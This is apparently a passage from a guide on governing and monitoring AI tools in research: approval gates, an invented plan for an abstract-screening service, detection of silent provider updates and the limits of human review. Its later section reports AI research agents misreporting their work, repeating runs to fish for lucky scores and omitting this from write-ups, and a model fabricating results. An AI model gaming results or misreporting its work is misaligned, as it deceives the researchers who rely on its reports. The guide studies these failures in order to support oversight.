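An approval gate is a point at which a named person must agree before a tool moves to its next stage. Crichton and colleagues consider the decision to deploy the most important gate, but they recommend several, including at least one between planning and implementation. For a research tool, three are usually enough:

- Before the institution buys or builds the tool, the approver examines its intended use and the error that the research can tolerate.
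- Before launch, the approver examines the results of the acceptance test. The Australian Government advises obtaining a written authorisation, with reasons, from the person accountable for the system.
- Before a new snapshot, prompt or purpose comes into use, the approver examines a repeat of the test.

AI Forum NZ's *Formalise AI Lifecycle Controls, Roles & Approval Gates* suggests building such checks into existing project procedures, and notes that even a lightweight version helps. The approver should not be the person who built the tool or argued for buying it. The approver also has to be free to refuse after the institution has spent money, when refusing is hardest.

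Approval gates work only for changes that somebody submits. A silent update bypasses them, which is a good reason to request a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Approval also has to be easy to repeat when plans change, or people will bypass it, as happened with the injection limit in the dye campaign.

### An oversight plan for the screening service

The preparations for the screening service fit on one page. The names, dates and figures in this plan are invented.

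| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | First screening of abstracts for reviews of drug trials; any other subject needs its own test |
| Owner | Head of the library's review service, with a named deputy; either can switch the service off for every team |
| Approver | Director of research |
| Baseline | 190 of 200 relevant abstracts found (95%), in a test of 4,000 abstracts on 15 January 2027 |
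| Version and settings | Exact snapshot, full prompt, pass score, software version |
| Logged fields | Review and abstract identifiers, date and time, snapshot, prompt version, score, the service's decision, the reviewer's decision if there is one |
| Alarm limit | 183 or fewer of the same 200 abstracts found; the owner investigates and may suspend the service |
| Fallback | Named reviewers screen by hand, at about 100 hours per 12,000 abstracts |
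| Exit terms | The university keeps its own copy of the log; the provider deletes the submitted text |
| Review date | 1 July 2027, or earlier if the snapshot changes or the provider announces its shutdown |

The alarm limit of 183 follows CESAR's second rule, because it is the highest count at which the interval stays below 95%. If recall fell to 88%, the service would find about 176. The baseline is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 91% to 97%. If the true figure is 91%, the review will miss 54 of its 600 relevant papers, not 30, and the approver should know this before agreeing to the launch.

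For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. A person who validated all 11,000 exclusions would save almost no time by using the service. Screening is not a high-risk use, so the university can reasonably choose lighter oversight. But AESIA warns that the less people can oversee a system, the more verification and governance it needs. Since nobody reads the exclusions, the university should not cut back on the test or the log.

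### What a small project can leave out

The European Commission encourages users of its research guidelines to adapt them proportionately. A researcher who asks a chatbot for background reading and opens every paper it suggests can omit the approval gates, alarm limits, separate logs and negotiated contract. The researcher is the owner, and an ordinary library search is the fallback. A notebook line recording the purpose, tool, version and date is enough.

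A project's size is a poor guide to which preparations it can skip. According to slides on evidence synthesis from the National Academies, acceptable performance should depend on the potential impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. A researcher working alone on a review that will guide treatment still needs to test the tool locally and log exclusions, because a missed trial could affect patients and nobody else is likely to find it.

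An institution-wide service needs every item in the plan. The institution also needs a register of its tools, because one fault can affect dozens of teams that do not know each other. The Australian Government recommends that the register list each system's accountable people, purpose, limitations, updates, test results and review dates. The institution should also record which teams use each tool so that it can warn them about faults.

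A laboratory agent needs further preparation even if only one person uses it, because it can waste samples or damage equipment before anyone reads a log. Crichton and colleagues recommend limiting the actions an agent can take and requiring human approval before costly ones. The laboratory should also test the emergency stop on the real equipment before the first campaign and make sure someone present can run the instrument by hand.

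### Hosted or self-hosted

The choice of where a tool runs affects most of these preparations, so it is best to make it early.

| | Hosted by a provider | Run by the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The institution chooses among the snapshots on offer, and the provider decides when each one ends | The institution decides on every change and can keep a version as long as it can run it |
| Cost | Low at the start, then usually rising with use | Hardware and skilled staff from the start, even when the tool is idle |
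| Security | Text leaves the institution; the provider maintains the system | Text can stay inside; the institution must secure and update the system |

Self-hosting alone does not make a tool secure. The European Commission tells research organisations to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the tools they govern, especially those connected to the internet. It also accepts tools governed by a trustworthy third party, such as a partner research organisation. This arrangement may suit a university that cannot afford its own hardware and staff.

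A hosted snapshot is a sensible choice for the screening service if the review will finish within months. Published abstracts are not confidential, and 12,000 of them are too few to justify a server. The case for self-hosting is much stronger for a review that the team will update for years, or for a tool that reads patient records. A university can also keep a self-hosted model as a fallback for a hosted one, if the fallback has passed the same acceptance test.

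## Monitoring a tool for errors and unannounced changes

Unannounced updates bypass approval gates, so someone also has to look for them. In the screening example, the library needs to notice that recall has fallen from 95% to 88% before many reviews rely on the results. It also needs to know the cause, because it can quickly fix a bad prompt that it wrote itself but can't fix a new model at the provider.

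### Three causes of worse results

A tool can start making more errors because its inputs have changed, even if the tool itself has not. Suppose a team submits abstracts of interview studies to the service, which the library tested only on drug trials. Recall may be lower on the new material, but repeating the acceptance test will not reveal this, because the test still consists of drug trials. The first signs are usually logged changes in the share of abstracts the service excludes, the length of the abstracts, or the database they come from. These signs are weak, since a new topic can simply have fewer relevant papers. To find out whether recall has fallen, people have to screen a sample of the new material themselves.

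The model can also change. The provider may point an alias to a new snapshot, train the model further, or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run). The model may then give different answers for the same test abstracts.

The remaining cause is a change in something around the model, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), a safety filter, the routing that assigns each request to a computer or model, or the retrieval index (the stored collection that a literature tool searches before it answers). If a safety filter starts to block abstracts about overdoses, recall will fall sharply for reviews of overdose treatment while the average across all reviews barely changes. If a journal is dropped from the retrieval index, the tool will stop finding its papers, although the model can still summarise them when a user pastes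 them in.

| What changed | Result on the old test abstracts | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same as before | Shifts in the subject, length or source of abstracts, or in the share excluded |
| Model | Different | A new version identifier, if the provider changes it; different answers from the bare model |
| Provider's prompt, filter or routing | Different, perhaps only on some subjects or at some times | Refusals or blank answers that cluster; different answers from the bare model |
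| Deployer's prompt, pass score or index | Different | Same answers as before from the bare model; an entry in the deployer's own change record |

The "bare model" in the table is the hosted model without the university's software. Because the university built the screening service itself, the library can test both the whole service and the bare model, using a saved prompt. If only the whole service gets worse, the fault is in the university's software. If both get worse, the cause is on the provider's side, and an outsider can rarely narrow it down further. A university that buys a finished service usually can't test the bare model, so it has to ask the company about the cause.

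### What NIST's workshops found

In March 2026, NIST issued *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories, which apply to the screening service roughly as follows:

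- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended. Here the main measure is recall.
- **Operational:** whether the service runs consistently. If requests time out and the software records each blank answer as an exclusion, recall falls even though the model is fine.
- **Human factors:** whether outputs are of high quality and people can understand the system.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse, for example through an abstract with hidden instructions to the model.
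- **Compliance:** whether the system follows laws and rules, such as a promise to delete submitted text.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether the system has wide effects, such as many reviews in one field missing the same kind of trial.

The gaps participants described are fairly basic. For functionality, they included how to set a performance baseline, how large a deviation should lead to action, and how to detect drift at all. Many participants lacked "ground truth" (correct answers to compare outputs with) because it is often late, expensive or unavailable. They also pointed to the work of tracking performance over long periods and the lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. Deployers often can't see enough of the systems they are supposed to monitor.

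This is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Lack of ground truth is less of a problem for screening than for many other research tools, because past reviews supply thousands of abstracts that people have already judged. A laboratory that uses an agent to propose new experiments has no comparable set of judged examples.

### A fixed test set for the screening service

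A fixed test set is a set of inputs with known answers that someone runs repeatedly to see whether a tool has changed. The library already has one from its acceptance test, with 200 relevant abstracts. Suppose the library adds abstracts from earlier reviews until the set has 400 relevant ones, and the service finds 380 of them, or 95%.

Measured recall varies by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation. For 400 abstracts and a baseline recall of 95%, it is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors below the baseline. Here the limit is about 91.7%, so the service triggers an alarm if it finds 366 or fewer of the 400 abstracts.

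With only 50 relevant abstracts, the standard error is about 3.1 points and the limit drops to about 85.8%, or 42 abstracts. If recall falls to 88%, the service will find about 44 of the 50, and the library will usually miss the change. The table shows how the chance of catching the change grows with the size of the set, assuming each test uses a fresh draw of abstracts.

| Relevant abstracts in the test | Alarm sounds at | Chance of a false alarm in one test | Chance of catching a fall to 88% |
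|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 or fewer found | 0.3% | 25% |
| 200 | 180 or fewer found | 0.3% | 84% |
| 400 | 366 or fewer found | 0.2% | 99% |

The library's oversight plan set a stricter limit of 183 out of 200. That limit would detect a fall to 88% about 95% of the time, but it would also give a false alarm in about one test in 40. This is a reasonable trade-off for a test that the library runs every few months, but a daily test would give a false alarm about every six weeks.

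The test set also needs irrelevant abstracts. If it contained only relevant ones, a service that passed every abstract to the reviewers would show perfect recall, and the test would not reveal that it saved them no work. A few hundred irrelevant abstracts are enough to reveal a large change in how many the service passes on.

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Published reviews list the studies they included, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers and do better on the test than on new abstracts. The library can reduce this risk by adding abstracts from recent or unpublished reviews each year. It should also keep the old abstracts, because only results on those can be compared with the original baseline.

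### Comparing answers record by record

The standard error describes how much results would vary if the library drew 400 new abstracts for each test. But the library reuses the same 400, and an unchanged service will mostly find the same ones again. Comparing only the totals ignores this overlap, so the library can detect smaller changes by comparing the answers for each abstract.

Suppose the service now misses nine abstracts that it used to find, and finds one that it used to miss. Its total falls from 380 to 372, or 93%, which is still above the alarm limit. But if nothing had changed, each of these ten differences would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the probability of at least nine losses would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. This calculation, called McNemar's test, works only if the baseline is an ordinary run. If the library picked the best of several runs as its baseline, losses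 would outnumber gains even if the service had not changed.

Comparing results record by record can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on how deployers can manage model updates, cites earlier work showing that an update can improve overall performance while making some individual answers worse, which researchers call "negative flips". If an update gained 15 relevant abstracts and lost 12, recall would rise slightly to 95.75%. A team reviewing children's medicine would still be worse off if most of the 12 lost abstracts reported trials in children.

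The library should also track how many answers flip between runs. Some flip even when nothing has changed, so the library should run the unchanged service several times at the start to find the usual number. If four answers usually flip and 27 flip after a weekend with no announced changes, something has probably changed, even if the average is the same.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

If the library runs a weekly test that has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it can expect about one false alarm every two years. With 20 tools, it can expect about ten a year. At a 5% threshold, which is common in research, the same 20 tools would produce about one false alarm a week, and the staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

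The simplest remedy is to repeat the test before investigating, because a drop in recall caused by chance seldom recurs at the same size. However, a second run can also miss a real fault if it is intermittent. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite a case from 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. If a similar fault cut the screening service's recall to 88% on 16% of requests, overall recall would fall only to 93.9%. The library has a better chance of noticing such a fault if it spreads its test over different days and hours and checks for refusals and blank answers as well as measuring recall.

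Someone should also check that the monitoring itself works. The library could run the test set through a much weaker model and see whether the alarm sounds and reaches the owner. In October 2026, an outside review by the evaluation group METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations of its most capable models.

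### What providers disclose about changes

Monitoring would be much easier if providers announced every change that matters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can find out about unannounced changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards its users, without corresponding public disclosure. A new safety filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same.

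Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, which run models for customers on their own infrastructure. The scorecard has 29 questions for model providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. They set the scoring rules in advance and used only public documents and ordinary customer access.

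| What outsiders could find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers in model names | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin, meaning request by name so that it stays the same | 5 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 |

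The average score was 44.4% of the 37-point maximum, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. A single rater did the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so it is unclear how often a second rater would have disagreed. The totals are less reliable than the zero in the last row, because the rater searched specifically for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero. A low score shows only that public evidence is missing, and the company may still be careful internally.

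Changelogs are common but of limited use for monitoring. Most record new models and prices, but only three or four of the nine providers document changes in how existing models behave (the paper gives both counts). An alias can also hide documented changes. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases.

Hosts also introduce differences. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how it quantises each model. Replicate keeps old versions available and gives every deployment a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files do. A researcher who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. Providers could therefore offer much firmer evidence of what they serve,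 at least for models whose files a host can hold.

A university should also check whether its contract allows it to test the service. Six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Such terms are unlikely to be aimed at a library that checks its own tool, but publishing the results without written permission might be riskier.

### Three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation

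Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence:

- A **capability trigger** applies when a change shifts results on a set of benchmarks beyond a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or introduces a new dangerous capability. The provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation.
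- A **drift trigger** applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A **component trigger** applies when the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the retrieval system or the routing. The provider would have to log and disclose the change within a set time.

The thresholds are illustrative, and no law has adopted the scheme. For research tools, the component trigger would probably help most. A fall in recall on abstracts is unlikely to show up in a provider's benchmarks, so the capability trigger would do little for the screening service. With a dated notice that the provider had changed a filter, the library could rerun its own test and work out which reviews to recheck.

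The drift trigger would help only if the provider's prompts resembled the research task. Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to these prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifted. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Detecting a change from outside

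Until providers disclose more, deployers can look for changes themselves. Several methods do this without access to a model's weights. They cost very little because they test only whether the model's answers have changed, not whether the answers are correct.

One way to detect unannounced changes is to track log probabilities. When a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every candidate a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" many times, averaged the numbers for each token and compared the averages from two periods. They then repeatedly shuffled the answers between the periods to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference.

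In tests on models the researchers had deliberately altered, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. Change rates varied by provider, with nine changes detected across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

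B3IT, a later method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's ordinary output. It runs the model at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely token. Most prompts then always produce the same first token, but for a few, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two answers disappears. The researchers find these prompts by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

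Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Most of the others have no such confirmation. The endpoints were also inexpensive, so this rate may not be typical of the leading models. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%.

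A third approach relies on the fact that language models asked to pick a random number, letter or colour tend to give certain answers more often, and that these answers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use this to check whether resellers provide the model they advertise. Their test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. For those four, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over 16 possible models behind the service.

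A library could use the same test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, but a positive result would not identify what had changed. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its system prompt or settings, the test often detected a difference, and for some models even minor changes frequently triggered it. The cause could therefore be the model, the prompt, a retrieval step or another part of the service. If the library ran the test daily at the usual 5% false-alarm level, it would also get about 18 false alarms a year, so it would need to set a stricter level.

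None of these methods measures recall. A change in how a model picks colours may not affect screening, and the provider may even have improved the model. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that after detecting a change, a deployer still has to decide which changes matter for its use and how much deviation it can tolerate.

For the screening service, it makes sense to combine the two kinds of test. A change detector that uses only a handful of prompts can run on the bare model every day. The library can run the full test set once a month and whenever the detector reports a change twice in a row, and should also run it after any change to its own prompt or software. The monthly run is still necessary when the detector reports no change, because the detector covers so few prompts and does not test the university's own software. Neither test shows whether recall has fallen on new kinds of abstracts,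 so people still have to check a sample of the live exclusions.

### The EU's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, using a documented process proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, which may come from deployers or other sources, throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

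The provider's technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. If a product already has a monitoring plan under laws such as those on medical devices, the provider may add the AI elements to that plan, as long as the result protects people equally well.

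The duty's start date is less clear. The European Union's postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 does not mention the chapter that contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. On that reading, providers already have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. It is more practical to read the duty as starting on the later dates, but a company that already sells such a product should get legal advice before relying on them.

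Article 72 does not cover the screening service, but it would cover a system that a university built to rank applicants, because the university would be the provider. The university would have to monitor the system's performance for as long as it was in use, even if the system ran on a hosted model that another company could change without telling the university.

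## What human checking of outputs can and cannot find

A fixed test set can show that a tool has changed, but a researcher about to cite a summary or publish a table needs to know whether that output is right. For most research tools, the last safeguard is a person who reads the output. How much that person can find depends on the kind of error and whether they have the means to look for it.

### What a reviewer needs

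Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. In research, a reviewer needs knowledge of the subject, access to the source, time, and the authority to reject the output. Suppose a doctoral student checks an AI summary of a drug trial. The student has to know enough about trials to notice that the reported effect is suspiciously large, and then read the trial itself. If the paper is behind a paywall, the student can judge only whether the summary is plausible, and language models rarely write implausible summaries. If the supervisor has already put the result in a grant application, the student may find the error but be unable to get it removed.

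For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act, which AESIA reproduces, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article does not list enough time to check outputs, although reviewers catch many errors only by looking things up.

In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When they were told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Throughout the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. By the experiment's accounting, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking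 per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewers were evidently language models, so the exact rates may not apply to people. But a university that advertises a tool as "97% accurate" gives its reviewers a similar reason not to check.

### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

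| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but the most experienced group still lost nearly half of its correct ratings. Other studies find smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it, while experts doing their own kind of work showed little or no bias. The radiologists are an exception, so hiring experts may not solve the problem for a university.

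Automation bias also grows as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and explanations from the AI do not reliably reduce it. This is a problem for literature tools, whose one-line summaries can take an hour to verify. One remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by recording their own decision first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, cites earlier evidence that such measures reduce over-reliance but users like them less.

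Fatigue makes rare errors especially hard to catch. In the screening example, about one exclusion in 370 is wrong when the service works normally. At 30 seconds per abstract, a person rereading the exclusions would go about three hours between errors, which gives them a reason to start reading faster. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

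### Experiments on human oversight

Adding a person does not always improve the result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore gained almost nothing from a better source of answers, which is a different failure from automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that training people to use AI increases the benefit.

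The evidence closest to research practice is more favourable. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out 280 complete social science projects on four datasets. Half of the 200 projects in the main experiment ran without human involvement. The other half used fixed code for the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Three experts, who did not know which set-up had produced each project, found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised projects and 16% of the supervised ones. The gap was widest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which were probably rare in the model's training data.

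Human approval accounts for only part of this improvement. Zhu and colleagues used the remaining 80 projects to test the two measures separately. Adding human approval reduced failures from 35% to 20% in projects with fixed code, and from 70% to 45% in projects without it. Each percentage comes from only 20 projects, so the drop from 35% to 20% is a drop from seven failures to four, which chance could easily produce.

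The scoring also favours human approval, because a project that a person refused to publish counted as a success. In the main experiment, 35% of the supervised projects lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because people had refused to publish many of the others. This is a fair way to score a safeguard, since an unpublished paper misleads nobody. But the 16% measures how many bad papers were published, and is little help in judging how many good ones the system produced.

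One case shows why the authority to reject a paper matters. An AI agent studied whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The AI's early drafts reported the test but understated the problem. Repeated AI reviews strengthened the warning, and the person in charge then refused to approve the paper.

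### Invented citations

Recent counts show that authors, reviewers and editors often miss invented citations, which should be the easiest errors to catch because anyone can search for the title.

In an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025 and reached one in 277 during the first seven weeks of 2026.

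*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 across three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Its estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years. Different methods probably explain most of the gap. The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references may lack. Zhao and colleagues searched for every cited title and measured how much the share of untraceable ones had risen since before language models became common. Their method finds more invented references but cannot prove that any particular reference is invented.

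Existing checks stop only some invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. In 2,241 biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the untraceable references remained in the published version.

Computer science papers also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references, according to a statement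 quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The detection company GPTZero later reported 100 in accepted papers (cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Telling reviewers to look for invented references evidently achieves little if they have no extra time to do it.

Software can help check references, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones. It is sensible to have software list suspect references and a person search for each one. ACL, the main scientific society for language technology, did this before publishing its 2026 conference papers and found more than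 100 papers, accepted after peer review, that cited non-existent work.

### Wrong summaries, missing studies and faulty code

If a tool cites a real paper but summarises it wrongly, a reference checker will not detect the error, so someone has to open the paper. Studies of data extraction, in which a tool copies facts from papers into a table, give some idea of how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* cites a test in which AI-assisted extraction was 91% accurate over 9,341 items from 63 studies, which leaves about 840 errors. Clinical results are harder to extract. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that even the best of the 2024 models it tested made errors in a fifth of the cells that recorded outcomes.

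Newer models still make errors that look correct. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 extracted details from orthopaedic papers. Most of their errors were small omissions, such as a missing range, but they sometimes assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first surgery with a later repair. Both operations appear in the paper, so a reviewer who only searches for the technique will find it and may conclude that the entry is correct.

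People checking the output cannot identify missing studies from it alone. They need another source, such as a separate search, a set of papers that any good search should find, or the records that were excluded.

Analysis code can also run without an error message and give the wrong answer, for example by dropping patients when it joins two tables. Counting the rows before and after each step will expose that fault, as will running the code on a tiny dataset with a known answer, but reading the final result usually won't. Among the 100 unsupervised projects in the study by Zhu and colleagues, 18 failed mainly because the text did not match the results, and one failed mainly because of faulty data processing. A reviewer with one hour might therefore do best to compare each claim in the text with the numbers behind it.

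### Overstated conclusions in the work of research agents

Overstated conclusions are hard to catch because each sentence may be true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a new method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. The better agent's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training.

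The write-ups by the two agents, Fable 5 and Sol, made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described supposedly new techniques at length without making clear that these had little effect or already existed. The researchers learned this from the agents' working transcripts and had to check every result. A journal reviewer with only the write-up would probably have had no way to know about the repeats.

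*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers who knew the research questions unusually well. The study gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help.

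The reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning. One agent tried a few signals for detecting changes in a model's input data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap". The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so their scores could be somewhat harsh. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work.

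Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the two projects, reported a negative result honestly, even though it had left its repeated runs out of the write-up for Epoch AI. The difference may be that Epoch AI gave it a score to beat. Whatever the reason, a model's honesty in one project is weak evidence that it will be honest in the next. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results".

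### What a sample of exclusions can show

The screening service excludes 11,000 abstracts, which is too many to reread for every review, so a reviewer could check a random sample instead. Reading 300 takes two and a half hours. Normally 30 of the 11,000 exclusions are wrong, and the reviewer would find about 0.8 of them on average. After the fault, 72 are wrong, and the average rises to about 2.

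These two situations are almost impossible to tell apart. A reviewer will find no wrong exclusions in 44% of samples when the service is normal, and in 14% of samples after the fault. If the library raises an alarm only when a reviewer finds three or more wrong exclusions in a sample, it will catch the fault less than a third of the time.

| Exclusions read | Reading time | Expected errors, normal | Expected errors, after the fault | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the fault |
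|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3 or more | 5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 2.7 | 6.5 | 6 or more | 5% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 17 hours | 5.5 | 13.1 | 10 or more | 3% | 87% |

The table assumes that the reader recognises every wrong exclusion, which is optimistic.

Even when a sample contains no errors, many relevant papers could have been missed. If a reviewer checks 300 exclusions and finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At that rate, about 110 of the 11,000 would be missed papers, and recall in a review with 600 relevant papers could be as low as 82%. The team can report that it checked 300 exclusions and found no errors, but it shouldn't present this as evidence that recall is still 95%.

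Review teams can get more from the same effort by pooling their samples. If seven teams each read 300 exclusions made by the same version of the service, together they are about as likely to catch the fault as one team that reads 2,000.

### Better ways to spend the reading time

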